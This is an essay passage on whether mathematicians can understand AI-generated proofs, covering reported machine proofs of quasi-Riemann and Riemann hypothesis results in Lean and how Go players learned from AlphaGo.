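But a badly written proof may contain an argument that people can easily understand, as one of the most important results in the release shows. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The function's inputs are complex numbers, and the real part of an input is how far to the right it lies. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that there is a fixed boundary below 1 with no zeros to the right of it. The boundary is 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another.

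Specialists made quick progress with the proof. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, reports that by 22 October the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed the 11/12 version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said within weeks that he had condensed the argument of the 49-page paper to half a page. It helped that the proof used methods Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed.

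Others soon built on the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) restates the 7/8 argument and moves the boundary further left, with AI assistance and Lean proofs. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), a person supplied the idea, a model wrote the first proof, and the person then improved it. Varying and strengthening an argument takes much more than checking its steps, but in these cases it is hard to tell how much the people understood themselves and how much of the work AI did.

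One can also build on a result without following its proof. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) uses the 7/8 boundary to improve the estimate of a number connected with the zeros. It states that nobody examined OpenAI's proof or its Lean version for the paper, and it makes its own theorem conditional on the 7/8 result.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally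 proved never to accept an incorrect argument.

At that point people had strong reason to believe the conclusion but very little idea why it was true. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). This proof is the obvious candidate for a machine proof beyond human understanding.

Alpöge did know a good deal about the method. In the announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he guided Claude to the right setting by analogy with a simpler case, and that the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. He was most astonished by Claude's suggestion to link together a huge number of operations called theta lifts, which carry information from one family of functions to another. For a sum of length X, the chain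 has about √X links, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a chain of about a thousand. Mathematicians have known about theta lifts for decades, but the number Claude used surprised Alpöge, and he could convey that to other specialists in a sentence.

The original proof's length was also misleading, because the proof could be made much shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and another of about 76,000. At ten seconds a line, someone reading without a break would need about five and a half years for the original and less than nine days for the shortest version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the shortest version, is also writing an account of the ideas with help from several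 AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long, and several intermediate results still lacked proofs that researchers could readily follow.

As of late November 2026, there was no known machine proof that people had failed to understand after a sustained attempt. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence that people can follow the steps in machine proofs. Mathematicians had had only days to study the Riemann proof, and most of the October manuscripts had received far less attention than the few famous ones. People also work hardest to understand the results most closely connected to what they already know.

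A shorter proof may not be enough for people to understand a result, either. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof its "penumbra", according to Superinteressante. People who spend years on a problem learn which approaches fail and why, and which steps the argument depends on. They usually include some of this in what they write. When a machine finds the proof, people may have to acquire that knowledge afterwards, by changing assumptions to see where the proof fails or by looking for simpler cases.

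Lean proofs are a poor place to find concepts that people lack. Every new concept in a Lean proof must ultimately be defined in terms of concepts the system already has. People can therefore always represent it by an accurate description, though they may not grasp it intuitively. A definition could still be too long and strange for anyone to think with. Researchers could look for such a definition by checking whether any intermediate definition in these proofs shortens many arguments but still baffles mathematicians who have worked with it for years.

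### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it played a move so unusual that some professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake.

In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any person to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also departed from earlier games more often, and their new moves were more often good.

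Some of this improvement could come from memorisation. A professional who copies a program's openings will get higher ratings from a similar program, whether or not he knows why the moves are good. But once the opponent does something unexpected, memorised moves no longer apply, and the player must judge a position that no one has shown him. Other changes in how professionals trained in those years could also explain some of the improvement. The study covers far more people than the experiment in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's chess, but it has less control over what they learned.

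One change in opening play suggests that at least some of the learning was more than imitation. Teachers used to warn students against invading a corner early, because it lets the opponent build a strong wall of stones facing the centre. Programs often invaded early, and professionals now do too, explaining that the wall is worth less and the corner more than people thought. Players had all the concepts for this explanation long before AlphaGo but had been weighing them wrongly.

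However, programs remain much stronger than people, and many of their choices have no such explanation. A program may rate one move half a point above another after examining thousands of continuations. Professionals can play through as many of these as they like and often find no reason for the difference that they could use in their next game.
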